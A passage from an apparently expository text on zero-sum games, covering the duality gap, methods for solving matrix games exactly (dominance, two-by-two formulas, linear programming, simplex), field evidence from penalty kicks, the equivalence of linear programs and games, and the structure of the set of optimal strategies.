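F(z) · z = ax² + cy²,

so if a and c are positive, small simultaneous steps against F bring the players closer to the origin. If a and c are both zero, F is at right angles to the direction of the origin, and the players circle it. But to measure the distance to a solution, one has to know the solution already.

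In the quadratic family, every game is the sum of a potential game and a purely rotating one, because F is the sum of the fields (ax, cy) and (by, −bx). *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) reports that not every game can be split this way. The Jacobian at each point always splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, but these parts need not be the Jacobians of two games.

### What a solution does minimise

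At a saddle point, x* minimises φ and y* maximises ψ, so the pair minimises the duality gap φ(x) − ψ(y). The gap is zero only at a saddle point, unlike the sum of the players' losses, which is always zero.

The same idea works for games with more players. We add up the most each player could gain by moving alone and look for a point where the total is zero. Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda introduced the underlying function in 1955. *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* (2025) restates the result that the total is never negative and is zero exactly at the equilibria.

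If f is convex-concave, the gap is jointly convex in x and y. φ(x) is the maximum over y′ of f(x, y′), and each of these functions is convex in x. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is convex. Likewise, −ψ(y) is convex because it is the maximum over x′ of −f(x′, y), and each of these functions is convex in y. The gap is the sum of φ(x) and −ψ(y), so it is jointly convex. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) uses this fact to treat matrix games as minimisation problems.

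Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a method that lowers the gap cannot get stuck at a pair that is only locally best. We also know the target in advance, since the minimum is zero whenever a saddle point exists. For the quadratic family with a and c positive, the maximiser's best reply to x is y = bx/c, and the minimiser's best reply to y is x = −by/a. Substituting these replies gives

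gap(x, y) = ½(a + b²/c)x² + ½(c + b²/a)y².

The surface of f is a saddle, but the surface of the gap is a bowl with its lowest point at the solution.

In this example the gap also limits the distance to the solution, which a small gap does not do in general. *On Lower Iteration Complexity Bounds for the Saddle Point Problems* (2019) derives such a limit for every payoff that is *strongly* convex-concave. This means that f curves upwards in x at least as sharply as (μ/2)x² and downwards in y at least as sharply as −(ν/2)y², for some positive μ and ν. The gap is then at least

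(μ/2)|x − x*|² + (ν/2)|y − y*|².

The earlier payoff δxy has no curvature in either variable, so this limit does not apply to it.

### What it costs to minimise the gap

Evaluating the gap requires two inner optimisations, one for each player's best reply. These are easy in a matrix game and feasible even in limit hold'em, but in games between neural networks, exact best replies usually can't be computed in practice. Letcher and colleagues therefore list the lack of a measure of progress among the main problems of training such networks against each other.

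An approximate inner solution can be useless if f is not concave in y. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the example

f(x, y) = max(xy, 0)², with y between −1 and 1,

for which φ(x) = x². At x = 1 the best reply is y = 1, and the slope of φ is 2. But a program that searches for the best reply by following the slope may start at a negative y, where f is zero and flat, and stop there. With that y, the slope in x is also zero, so the minimiser would stay at x = 1 although φ is smallest at x = 0. If f were concave in y, this could not happen, because a point with zero slope would be a best reply.

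The gap can also be infinite. For xy on the whole plane, it is infinite everywhere except at the origin, so it doesn't show which way to move. *Generalized Optimistic Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (2022) mentions one remedy, which is to restrict the inner optimisations to bounded sets. These sets must contain a solution. For the payoff (x − 5)², restricting the minimiser's replies to [−1, 1] gives a restricted gap of (x − 5)² − 16. This is zero at x = 1, which is not a solution, and −16 at the solution, x = 5.

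Another difficulty is that φ may have kinks even if f is smooth. *Danskin's theorem* shows where they occur when Y is compact and f and its gradient in x are continuous. If there is only one best reply to x, the gradient of φ is the gradient of f in x with that reply held constant. If there are several, the slope of φ in any direction is the largest of the slopes they give. *A Primal-Dual Smoothing Framework for Max-Structured Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) proves a version that does not require f to be convex in x. *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (2026) adds that wherever φ is differentiable, all the best replies give the same gradient. Kinks therefore occur where best replies give different gradients.

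In matrix games this often happens at the solution itself. By the support test, every row in the maximiser's optimal mixture is a best reply to x*. These rows usually have different slopes, because their entries differ. In matching pennies the gap is

|2p − 1| + |2q − 1|,

which has a kink at the solution, p = q = ½. Its slope in p is 2 or −2 everywhere else, however close p is to ½. A method whose steps are a constant multiple of the slope will therefore tend to overshoot.

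Fercoq (2025), in *Proximal gradient descent on the smoothed duality gap*, smooths out the kinks by charging each player for moving away from the current pair. For a positive number β, the smoothed gap is the maximum over x′ and y′ of

f(x, y′) − f(x′, y) − (β/2)|x′ − x|² − (β/2)|y′ − y|².

For the convex-concave payoffs that Fercoq studies, the smoothed gap is still never negative and is zero exactly at the saddle points. For xy on the whole plane, it equals (x² + y²)/(2β), where β is the smoothing parameter, so it is smooth and finite everywhere. But the smoothed gap is not convex in general, so a method that minimises it may stop at a point that is not a saddle point. To address this, Fercoq gradually reduces β, which brings the function closer to a convex one, and proves that the smoothed gap then converges to zero.

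Minimising |F|², the squared length of the game vector field, takes less computation because it needs no inner optimisation. For xy, |F|² equals x² + y² and has its minimum at the solution. But for −x² + y² it equals 4(x² + y²), and its minimum is at the origin, where each player can do better by moving away. Letcher and colleagues show that a method that partly follows the slope of |F|² can even converge to the maximum of a loss that both players are trying to minimise. Minimising |F|² can also fail when the domain has a boundary, even if the payoff is convex-concave. For x + y on the unit square, |F|² equals 2 everywhere, so minimising it does not single out the solution (0, 1).

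## Solving a matrix game exactly

If a game's payoffs fit in a small table, a few comparisons and linear equations give an exact solution. The steps usually go in this order.

1. Look for a cell that is already a saddle point. This takes one pass through a table of any size.
2. Delete every action that does no better than some other action, or some mixture of actions, whatever the opponent does.
3. If each player has two actions left and no cell is a saddle point, use a closed formula.
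4. If one player has two actions left and the other has more, draw a graph with one line for each of the other player's actions.
5. In all other cases, solve a linear program. This works for every matrix game, so the earlier steps are shortcuts.

### Pure saddle points and dominated actions

Consider a game with three rows and four columns, where the maximiser again chooses the row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Row minimum |
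|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Column maximum** | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | |

A cell is a saddle point if its entry is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. This matrix has none, because the largest row minimum is 1 and the smallest column maximum is 4. The players therefore have to mix, and the value lies between 1 and 4.

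One row *dominates* another if its entry is at least as large in every column. For the minimiser, one column dominates another if its entry is at least as small in every row. A mixture can also dominate an action. Neither row 1 nor row 2 alone dominates row 3, but playing row 1 with probability 2/5 and row 2 with probability 3/5 gives expected payoffs of 2.6, 3.2, 4.2 and 3.6 in the four columns, each higher than row 3's payoff in that column. A maximiser who gives row 3 any probability could raise the payoff against every column by moving that probability to this mixture, so no optimal strategy uses row 3.

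After row 3 is deleted, column 1 dominates column 4, because in the two remaining rows the minimiser loses 5 and 1 with column 1 but 6 and 2 with column 4. Column 1 did not dominate column 4 before, because column 4 had the smaller entry in row 3. Deleting column 4 leaves a game with two rows and three columns, in which no action is dominated.

When entries tie, deleting a dominated action still leaves the value unchanged but may discard an optimal strategy. If the rows are (1, 2) and (1, 1), the top row dominates the bottom one, but both are optimal because each guarantees the game's value of 1.

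Deletion may also leave actions that no optimal strategy uses. In the card-guessing game, the guesser never needs plan a, which is to guess 1, then 2, then 3. But plan a is the only best reply to a hider who picks card 1 with probability 0.7 and card 2 with probability 0.3, so no other plan or mixture dominates it.

### Two actions for each player

If a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has no pure saddle point, then a and d are either both larger than b and c or both smaller. Suppose first that a ≥ b. Since b is the smallest entry in its row but not a saddle point, it cannot be the largest in its column, so d > b. Then d is the largest entry in its column, so it cannot be the smallest in its row, and d > c. Applying the same reasoning to c and then a gives a > c and a > b. If a ≤ b, the same argument gives all four inequalities reversed.

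Each pure action then has a single best reply, and the best reply to that reply is the other action. Both players therefore have to mix. By the support test, each player's mixture must make the opponent's two actions equally good. Let p be the probability that the minimiser plays column 1 and q the probability that the maximiser plays row 1. The minimiser chooses p so that both rows pay the same:

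pa + (1 − p)b = pc + (1 − p)d.

The maximiser chooses q so that both columns cost the same:

qa + (1 − q)c = qb + (1 − q)d.

Solving these equations and substituting gives

p = (d − b)/D, q = (d − c)/D, v = (ad − bc)/D, where D = a + d − b − c.

Since D is the sum of d − b and a − c, which have the same sign, p lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for q.

The formula can fail if the table has a pure saddle point, which is why step 1 comes first. For rows (4, 3) and (1, 2), the formula gives p = −½ and v = 2½, but the actual value is 3, the top-right entry.

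### Two actions against several

The game left over from the first example has rows (5, 2, 0) and (1, 4, 7). If the maximiser plays row 1 with probability q, the expected payments in the three columns are

column 1: 1 + 4q

column 2: 4 − 2q

column 3: 7 − 7q.

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against q. The minimiser will choose the column with the lowest payment, so the maximiser's guarantee ψ(q) is the height of the lowest line at q. The maximiser chooses the q that makes ψ(q) largest.

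| q | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | ψ(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| ½ | 3 | 3 | 3½ | **3** |
| 3/5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The highest point is at q = ½, where the rising line for column 1 crosses the falling line for column 2, and the value is 3. Column 3 has a higher payoff there, so the minimiser does not use it. Applying the two-by-two formula to columns 1 and 2 gives p = ⅓. In the full table, the minimiser's mixture gives expected payoffs of 3, 3 and 8/3 in the three rows, and the maximiser's gives 3, 3, 3½ and 4 in the four columns. The largest row payoff and the smallest column payoff are both 3, so the duality gap is zero.

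If the minimiser is the player with two actions, each row gives a line in p. The minimiser's guarantee φ(p) is the height of the highest line at p, and the solution is at the lowest point of φ. With three actions the lines become planes, which are impractical to draw.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in soccer is close to a two-by-two game. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, too fast for the goalkeeper to see where it is going and then move, so the kicker and the goalkeeper choose sides at the same time. The kicker is the maximiser, the goalkeeper is the minimiser, and the payoff is the probability of a goal.

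*Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) uses data on 1,417 penalties from professional matches between September 1995 and June 2000, most of them in Spain, Italy and England. A kicker's natural side is the goalkeeper's right for a right-footed kicker and the goalkeeper's left for a left-footed one. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's weak side | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's natural side |
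|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to the weak side** | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| **Kicker shoots to the natural side** | 92.91 | 69.92 |

No cell is a saddle point, because the goalkeeper wants the sides to match and the kicker wants them to differ. If the goalkeeper goes to the weak side with probability p, the kicker's two shots are equally good when

58.30p + 94.97(1 − p) = 92.91p + 69.92(1 − p).

This simplifies to 25.05 = 59.66p, so p = 41.99 per cent. If the kicker shoots to the weak side with probability q, the goalkeeper's two choices are equally good when

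58.30q + 92.91(1 − q) = 94.97q + 69.92(1 − q),

which gives 22.99 = 59.66q and q = 38.54 per cent. Substituting either probability gives a value of 79.57 per cent.

The formula implies that a kicker who gets better at scoring on the weak side when the goalkeeper goes the other way should shoot there less often. If those shots always scored, so that 94.97 became 100, the kicker should shoot to the weak side only 35.5 per cent of the time, because the goalkeeper would cover it more often, 46.5 per cent of the time. The kicker would still benefit, since the value would rise to 80.6 per cent.

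### How closely people follow the theory

The players' actual choices were close to the predicted ones.

| | Predicted (per cent) | Observed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kickers shooting to the weak side | 38.54 | 39.98 |
| Goalkeepers going to the weak side | 41.99 | 42.31 |

The observed mixtures have a duality gap of about 0.6 percentage points. If both sides had chosen evenly, the gap would have been 5.8 points.

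Averages over many players can hide individual errors, so Palacios-Huerta also tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had taken part in at least 30 penalties each. The theory predicts that each player will be equally successful on both sides. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejected this prediction for three of the 42 players, and chance alone would produce about two rejections. A joint test of all 42 did not reject the prediction (p = 0.39).

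A kicker's success rates are equal when the goalkeepers are mixing correctly, so the test on kickers is evidence about goalkeepers, and vice versa. In simulations where the opponents chose sides evenly, the joint test detected this error in 70 per cent of cases for kickers and 92 per cent for goalkeepers. The individual tests are much weaker. One kicker scored with 93 per cent of 14 shots to the weak side and 69 per cent of 26 to the natural side, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

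The theory also predicts that a player's choices are independent from one penalty to the next, since an opponent could exploit any pattern. Palacios-Huerta counted each player's *runs*, unbroken sequences of kicks or dives to the same side. An unusually high or low count would suggest that the player switched sides more or less often than independent choices would produce. The test rejected independence for two of the 42 players, again about as many as chance would produce.

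Kicks down the centre made up 7.5 per cent of the total. Palacios-Huerta counted them as shots to the natural side because professionals told him that the two were equally easy. His figures imply that about 87 per cent of centre kicks scored, compared with just under 80 per cent of the others, which suggests that kickers may have used the centre too rarely. However, there were only about a hundred centre kicks, and he reports that the tests did not reject equal success rates when he treated the centre as a third action.

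Later work on soccer mostly agrees. *Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play* (2018) found equal payoffs on both sides in German professional matches and could not reject the hypothesis that choices were random. According to an abstract in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021), Palacios-Huerta found the same for Diego Maradona's penalties. In South American leagues, however, some players' choices depended on what their opponents had done before.

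In *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (2025), junior players faced the same opponents repeatedly. Their behaviour was consistent with the theory overall, although the least experienced goalkeepers tended to repeat each other's actions. The tests rejected the theory when all pairs were treated as playing the same game. This is expected if scoring rates differ between pairs, because each pair then has its own optimal mixtures.

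People do worse in the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta describes the results of earlier experiments on zero-sum games as mixed and often negative, and people who try to produce random sequences usually switch too often. In a 2001 study by Mark Walker and John Wooders, professional tennis players won equally often when serving to either side, but they also switched sides too often. A later study with more tennis data found that the choices were independent as well.

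Experience and the opponent's behaviour are both plausible explanations for the difference. Against a goalkeeper who mixes optimally, a kicker scores 79.57 per cent of the time with any mixture, so a wrong mixture does not lower the scoring rate until the goalkeeper notices and adjusts. Professional players keep records of their opponents' penalties, while a laboratory subject may face someone who never exploits the error.

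### The two linear programs

A *linear program* is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. To write a game with m rows and n columns in this form, start from what the minimiser wants, which is to hold every pure reply to at most v. Row i pays a_i1 x_1 + … + a_in x_n on average, so the program is

minimise v

subject to a_i1 x_1 + … + a_in x_n ≤ v for every row i,

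x_1 + … + x_n = 1,

x_j ≥ 0 for every column j.

The number v is a variable here, along with the probabilities. As before, only pure replies need checking. The smallest possible v is the min-max value.

We can find lower limits on v by combining the constraints. Multiply the inequality for row i by a number y_i ≥ 0, where the y_i add up to 1, and add the results:

yᵀAx ≤ v.

The left side is also an average of the column payoffs, weighted by the probabilities in x, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. If every column pays at least u against y, then u ≤ v. The best lower limit obtainable in this way is the solution of

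maximise u

subject to y_1 a_1j + … + y_m a_mj ≥ u for every column j,

y_1 + … + y_m = 1,

y_i ≥ 0 for every row i.

This is the *dual* of the minimiser's program, and it is also the maximiser's problem, since u is the payment that y guarantees. The multipliers on the minimiser's constraints are therefore the maximiser's probabilities.

By the *strong duality theorem*, if a linear program and its dual each have a *feasible* solution (one that satisfies all the constraints), then both have optimal solutions with the same value. Both programs here are feasible, because any mixture x satisfies the minimiser's constraints when v is the largest entry in the table, and any mixture y satisfies the maximiser's when u is the smallest entry. The optimal v and u are therefore equal, which is von Neumann's minimax theorem.

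If every entry is positive, a change of variables removes v from the constraints. The value v is then positive too, so we can divide each constraint by it and write x′_j for x_j/v. The new variables add up to 1/v, so making v small means making their sum large:

maximise x′_1 + … + x′_n

subject to a_i1 x′_1 + … + a_in x′_n ≤ 1 for every row i, and x′_j ≥ 0 for every column j.

At the solution, v is 1 divided by the sum of the x′_j, and multiplying each x′_j by v recovers the probabilities. If some entries in the table are not positive, one can first add a large enough constant to every entry, then subtract it from the value at the end.

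### A three-by-three example

Take rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. A win with rock earns 1, a win with paper earns 2, and a win with scissors earns 3.

| | Minimiser plays rock | Minimiser plays paper | Minimiser plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximiser plays rock** | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **Maximiser plays paper** | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| **Maximiser plays scissors** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

No cell is a saddle point and no action dominates another. Adding 4 to every entry makes the table positive, and the program becomes

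maximise x′_1 + x′_2 + x′_3

subject to

rock: 4x′_1 + 2x′_2 + 5x′_3 ≤ 1

paper: 6x′_1 + 4x′_2 + x′_3 ≤ 1

scissors: 3x′_1 + 7x′_2 + 4x′_3 ≤ 1,

with all three variables non-negative.

Dantzig's *simplex method* solves such a program by moving between corners of the feasible set. Raghavan describes each step as a move to an adjacent corner with a better objective value. The method stops when no adjacent corner has a better value. Here it can start with all three variables at zero.

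1. Raise x′_1. The paper constraint stops it at 1/6.
2. Raise x′_3, lowering x′_1 just enough to keep the paper constraint at equality. Each unit of x′_3 costs only a sixth of a unit of x′_1, so the sum grows. The rock constraint stops it at x′_3 = 1/13, where x′_1 is 2/13.
3. Raise x′_2, keeping both of those constraints at equality. This requires x′_1 = (2 − 9x′_2)/13 and x′_3 = (1 + 2x′_2)/13, so the sum is (3 + 6x′_2)/13, which still grows. The scissors constraint stops it at x′_2 = 1/24.

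Rescaling each corner gives a strategy for the minimiser. The last column subtracts the 4 again.

| x′ | Rock, paper, scissors | Most the minimiser can pay on average |
|---|---|---|
| (1/6, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (2/13, 0, 1/13) | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1/8, 1/24, 1/12) | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 0 |

The final strategy is optimal because, if the maximiser uses the same probabilities, every column has a payoff of 0 and the gap is zero. Both players play rock half the time, although a win with it earns the least. A win with paper earns twice as much, but paper can lose 3 to scissors, and they play it only one time in six.

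The value is 0 because the game is *symmetric*. Exchanging the players' roles reverses the sign of every entry, so each player can guarantee at least as much as the other.

Some algorithms solve any linear program with rational data in time polynomial in the size of the data, so a table that fits in memory is usually manageable.

### Turning a linear program into a game

In October 1947 Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann. As von Stengel recounts, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his minimax theorem. The minimax theorem follows easily from duality. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem requires turning every linear program into a game, and the usual proof was incomplete for over sixty years.

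Take a general linear program and its dual:

maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0;

minimise bᵀy subject to yᵀA ≥ cᵀ and y ≥ 0.

For example, x could list the quantities a factory makes, c the profit on each product and b the available materials. y would then list prices for the materials. Any feasible x and y satisfy cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ bᵀy, which is called *weak duality*. So if cᵀx = bᵀy, x and y are both optimal.

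In 1951 Dantzig combined both programs into one symmetric game, with the payoff matrix

| | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | A | −b |
| **x** | −Aᵀ | 0 | c |
| **t** | bᵀ | −cᵀ | 0 |

Each player's mixture has three parts, which are a list y with one probability for each constraint, a list x with one for each variable, and a single probability t. Since the game is symmetric, its value is 0. An optimal strategy for the minimiser holds every row to at most 0, which means

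Ax ≤ tb, yᵀA ≥ tcᵀ and bᵀy ≤ cᵀx.

If t is positive, dividing x and y by t gives feasible solutions of the two programs with bᵀy ≤ cᵀx. By weak duality, they are optimal.

If bᵀy is less than cᵀx, weak duality rules out a positive t, so t = 0. Then Ax ≤ 0 and yᵀA ≥ 0, and either cᵀx is positive or bᵀy is negative. If cᵀx is positive, adding multiples of x to any feasible solution of the original program raises its objective without limit, so the dual is infeasible. If bᵀy is negative, the same argument applied to the dual shows that the original program is infeasible.

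The remaining case is t = 0 with bᵀy = cᵀx, and here the game's solution says nothing about the programs. Von Stengel gives a small example, which is to maximise x_2 subject to x_2 ≤ 1, where x_1 and x_2 are non-negative. The answer is plainly x_2 = 1. Dantzig's game for it is

| | y | x_1 | x_2 | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **x_1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x_2** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
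| **t** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The minimiser can guarantee 0 by always playing the column x_1, which has t = 0 and gives no information. Another optimal strategy plays y, x_2 and t with probability ⅓ each, and dividing by t gives the correct answer, x_2 = 1 and y = 1. The game does not favour this strategy over the first. Changing the numbers slightly does not reliably help. If the objective were εx_1 + x_2 for some small positive ε, for example, the program would have no maximum.

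Dantzig pointed out this case himself. *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games* (Adler, 2013) explains why the usual way of closing the gap was unsatisfactory. Textbook proofs, including Raghavan's, show that some optimal strategy is always informative, but they rely on a version of *Farkas' lemma*. By this lemma, either Ax = b has a solution with x ≥ 0, or some y satisfies yᵀA ≥ 0 and yᵀb < 0. Since Farkas' lemma proves strong duality directly, these proofs do not need the minimax theorem.

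Adler repaired the method and the proof. To solve a linear program with a single game, he added a large upper limit on the sum of the variables. This rules out the uninformative case, and a large enough limit does not affect whether the program has a solution. Such a limit is easy to calculate if the data are rational, but Adler did not know of an efficient way to calculate one for arbitrary real data.

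For real data, Adler solves a sequence of games. If a game's solution does not settle whether Ax = b has a solution x ≥ 0, it still gives a nonzero vector x̃ ≥ 0 with Ax̃ = 0. Adding a large enough multiple of x̃ to any solution of Ax = b gives another solution that is positive wherever x̃ is positive. The variables in those positions therefore need no sign constraints and can be eliminated, so a problem with n variables takes at most n games. Adler also derived Farkas' lemma, and hence strong duality, from the minimax theorem.

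Adler's proof that his one-game method works relies on strong duality, so the method can't be used to prove that theorem. *A canonical game* (Brooks and Reny, 2023) gives a single game that can be used both to solve the primal and dual programs and to prove strong duality. The minimiser proposes solutions to the two programs, the maximiser picks a constraint, and the minimiser pays the amount by which the proposal violates it. If the value of the game is 0, any optimal strategy for the minimiser gives optimal solutions to both programs. If the value is positive, any optimal strategy for the maximiser proves that at least one of the programs is infeasible. Strong duality therefore follows directly from the minimax theorem.

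Von Stengel achieves the same with a smaller change to Dantzig's game. He adds one row for the maximiser, with 1 in every column except t, where the entry is −M for some large M. In the example above, M = 3 is large enough. The new row's payoff is then (1 − t) − 3t = 1 − 4t, which is at most 0 only if t is at least ¼. Always playing x_1 now gives a payoff of 1 against the new row, so it is no longer optimal. He also gives a shorter version of Adler's proof that the minimax theorem implies strong duality.

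The equivalence is weaker for *conic programs*, which replace the condition x ≥ 0 with the condition that x lies in a convex cone, such as the set of positive semidefinite matrices. Dimou (2023), in *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs*, proved that conic duality still gives the minimax theorem for a large class of games. Dimou also proved that the converse can fail when the game's value is zero, because a conic program and its dual can both be feasible and still have different optimal values.

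## Describing the full set of solutions

The simplex method stops at one saddle point, but a game may have others. All saddle points of a zero-sum game have the same value, and each player can choose any of their own optimal strategies without knowing which one the opponent has chosen.

### Why saddle points are interchangeable

Every saddle point gives the same payment, the value v of the game. A pair is a saddle point exactly when the minimiser's strategy guarantees a payment of at most v and the maximiser's strategy guarantees at least v. Each condition involves only one player's strategy, so if (x*, y*) and (x′, y′) are saddle points, (x*, y′) and (x′, y*) are too. The saddle points are therefore all the pairs (x, y) with x in X*, the set of the minimiser's optimal strategies, and y in Y*, the set of the maximiser's optimal strategies.

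Neither property holds for two-player games in general. Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both go to the café, 1 if both go to the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at the café and meeting at the station are both Nash equilibria, but their payoffs differ. If one friend follows the café equilibrium and the other the station equilibrium, both get 0. The average of the two equilibria, in which each friend tosses a fair coin, is not an equilibrium. Against a friend who tosses a coin, going to the café earns 1 on average and going to the station earns ½, so each would rather always go to the café.

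This game has a third and final equilibrium, in which each friend goes to the café with probability ⅓. Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost every finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) points out that a zero-sum game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, because any mixture of two solutions is also a solution.

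### Convexity and uniqueness

A strategy x is optimal exactly when f(x, y) ≤ v for every y. If f is convex or quasi-convex in x, the points x that satisfy this inequality for a fixed y form a convex set. X* is the intersection of these sets over all y, so it is convex too. By the same argument, Y* is convex if f is concave or quasi-concave in y. Therefore, if a player has two optimal strategies, every strategy on the segment between them is also optimal.

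The minimiser's optimal strategy is unique if f(x, y*) is strictly convex in x for some optimal y*. Suppose x₁ and x₂ were two different optimal strategies. Both give the payment v against y*, so by strict convexity their midpoint would give less than v. This is impossible because y* guarantees the maximiser at least v. Similarly, the maximiser's optimal strategy is unique if f(x*, y) is strictly concave in y for some optimal x*.

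Strictness is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. The payoff x²/2 + xy is strictly convex in x but only linear in y, yet the maximiser's only optimal strategy is y = 0, because ψ(y) = minₓ (x²/2 + xy) = −y²/2. Without the term xy, every y would be optimal.

Expected payoffs in a matrix game are linear in each player's mixed strategy, so they are never strictly convex, and whether the solution is unique depends on the entries of the payoff matrix. The minimiser's set of optimal strategies, X*, contains every x that satisfies the constraints of the minimiser's linear program when v is fixed at the value of the game.

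A *polytope* is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear conditions. Segments, polygons and polyhedra are examples. A polytope has finitely many corners, or *vertices*, and every point in it is a mixture of them. Listing the vertices of X* and Y* is therefore enough to describe all the solutions of a matrix game.

### A game with an interval of solutions

ProofWiki's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Game with Multiple Solutions* gives a small example.

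| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Row 2** | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The minimiser can hold the payment to 2 by playing column 2. If the maximiser plays row 1 with probability q, the three columns cost

column 1: 4 − 3q

column 2: 2

column 3: 1 + 3q.

The minimum of these lines is 2 when q is between ⅓ and ⅔, and below 2 otherwise. The value of the game is therefore 2, and every q in that interval is optimal. ProofWiki gives both ends of the interval correctly, but its formula for the strategies in between is wrong because its two probabilities do not add up to 1.

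The minimiser has only one optimal strategy. Against a mixture x, the two row payoffs add up to 5x_1 + 4x_2 + 5x_3, which equals 4 + x_1 + x_3. If neither payoff exceeds 2, the sum is at most 4, so x_1 and x_3 must be zero.

The maximiser's choice of q matters only if the minimiser makes a mistake. Against column 1, q = ⅓ earns 3 and q = ⅔ earns 2, while against column 3 the payoffs are reversed. With q = ½, the maximiser earns 2½ against either mistake.

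### Which actions can appear in a solution

When q = ⅔, column 1 has an expected loss of 2, the same as column 2, yet no optimal strategy uses column 1. The support test for a single pair therefore does not show which actions other solutions might use. Because saddle points are interchangeable, any column used in an optimal x must pass the test against every optimal y. Column 1 fails at q = ⅓, where its expected loss is 3.

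The *equalizer theorem* is the converse. If a column's expected payoff is exactly v against every optimal y, then some optimal x plays that column with positive probability. Raghavan proves this with Farkas' lemma. We subtract v from every entry, so the value becomes 0, and suppose that column n has expected payoff 0 against every optimal y. It is enough to find a non-negative vector u with Au ≤ 0 and u_n = 1, because dividing u by its sum gives an optimal x that uses column n. If no such u exists, Farkas' lemma gives non-negative row weights for which the weighted sum of entries is at least 0 in every column and positive in column n. Dividing these weights by their sum gives an optimal y against which column n has a positive expected payoff, which contradicts the assumption.

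Shapley (1951), in *On Determining the Full Set of Solutions of a Finite Game*, uses the theorem to sort every action into exactly one of two groups. An action is *essential* if some optimal strategy uses it, and *inadmissible* if it does worse than v against some optimal strategy of the opponent. In the example, both rows and column 2 are essential, and columns 1 and 3 are inadmissible.

If a matrix game has only one solution, every action a player leaves unused does strictly worse than the value v against the opponent's optimal strategy. If an unused action achieved v, then by the equalizer theorem the player would have another optimal strategy that uses it.

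The theorem can fail when a player has infinitely many actions. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949) give an example on the unit square in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*. With the players' letters exchanged, it is f(x, y) = x² − xy. The only solution is x = y = 0, with value 0. Every y gives a payoff of 0 against x = 0, but only y = 0 is optimal.

### Finding the vertices from square blocks

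In 1950 Lloyd Shapley and R. N. Snow showed how to find every vertex by solving linear equations. Take a matrix game whose value is not zero, which we can always arrange by adding a constant to every entry. An optimal x and an optimal y are both vertices exactly when the table contains a square block B with the following properties:

- B has an inverse;
- x gives no probability to columns outside B, and y gives none to rows outside B;
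- every row of B pays v against x, and every column of B costs v against y.

The block then determines the strategies and the value. Writing **1** for a list of ones,

x = vB⁻¹**1**, y = v(Bᵀ)⁻¹**1**, v = 1/(**1**ᵀB⁻¹**1**),

where x and y now list only the probabilities inside the block. For a two-by-two block, these are the formulas for games with two actions each.

To see why such an x is a vertex, suppose it is the midpoint of two optimal strategies x′ and x″. Probabilities cannot be negative, so x′ and x″ are also zero outside the block. Against either strategy, the payment in every row is at most v. In each row of B the two payments average v, so both equal v. Hence Bx′ = Bx″, and since B is invertible, x′ = x″.

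The game with rows (1, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 1) has nine square blocks, of which six are single cells and three are 2×2. No cell is a saddle point, so only the 2×2 blocks remain.

| Columns in the block | Minimiser's strategy | q | Is the pair a saddle point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Column 2 | ⅔ | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Column 2 | ⅓ | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | Columns 1 and 3 equally | ½ | No |

The last pair fails because the minimiser's expected loss is 2½ with its mixture but only 2 with column 2. The pair's q is optimal but is not a vertex.

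This procedure always ends because a table has finitely many square blocks, but their number grows quickly with the table's size. A ten-by-ten table has 184,755. In practice, one finds a few vertices and then tests whether the list is complete.

### How the sizes of the two solution sets are related

For the test we need the dimensions of X* and Y*, where a point has dimension 0, a segment 1 and a polygon 2. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust proved that

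(number of essential rows) − (dimension of Y*) = (number of essential columns) − (dimension of X*).

In the example, this is 2 − 1 = 1 − 0.

Both sides equal the *rank* of the essential part of the table, which is the number of linearly independent columns it has. The formula for the rank again assumes that v is not zero. Averaging the vertices of X* gives an optimal x that uses every essential column and keeps the expected payoff of every inadmissible row below v. A small enough change to x leaves it optimal as long as the expected payoff of every essential row is still v. These conditions are linear equations, so the dimension of X* is the number of essential columns minus the rank. The same argument for the maximiser gives the dimension of Y*.

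Shapley works through a larger game, whose value is 3/2.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
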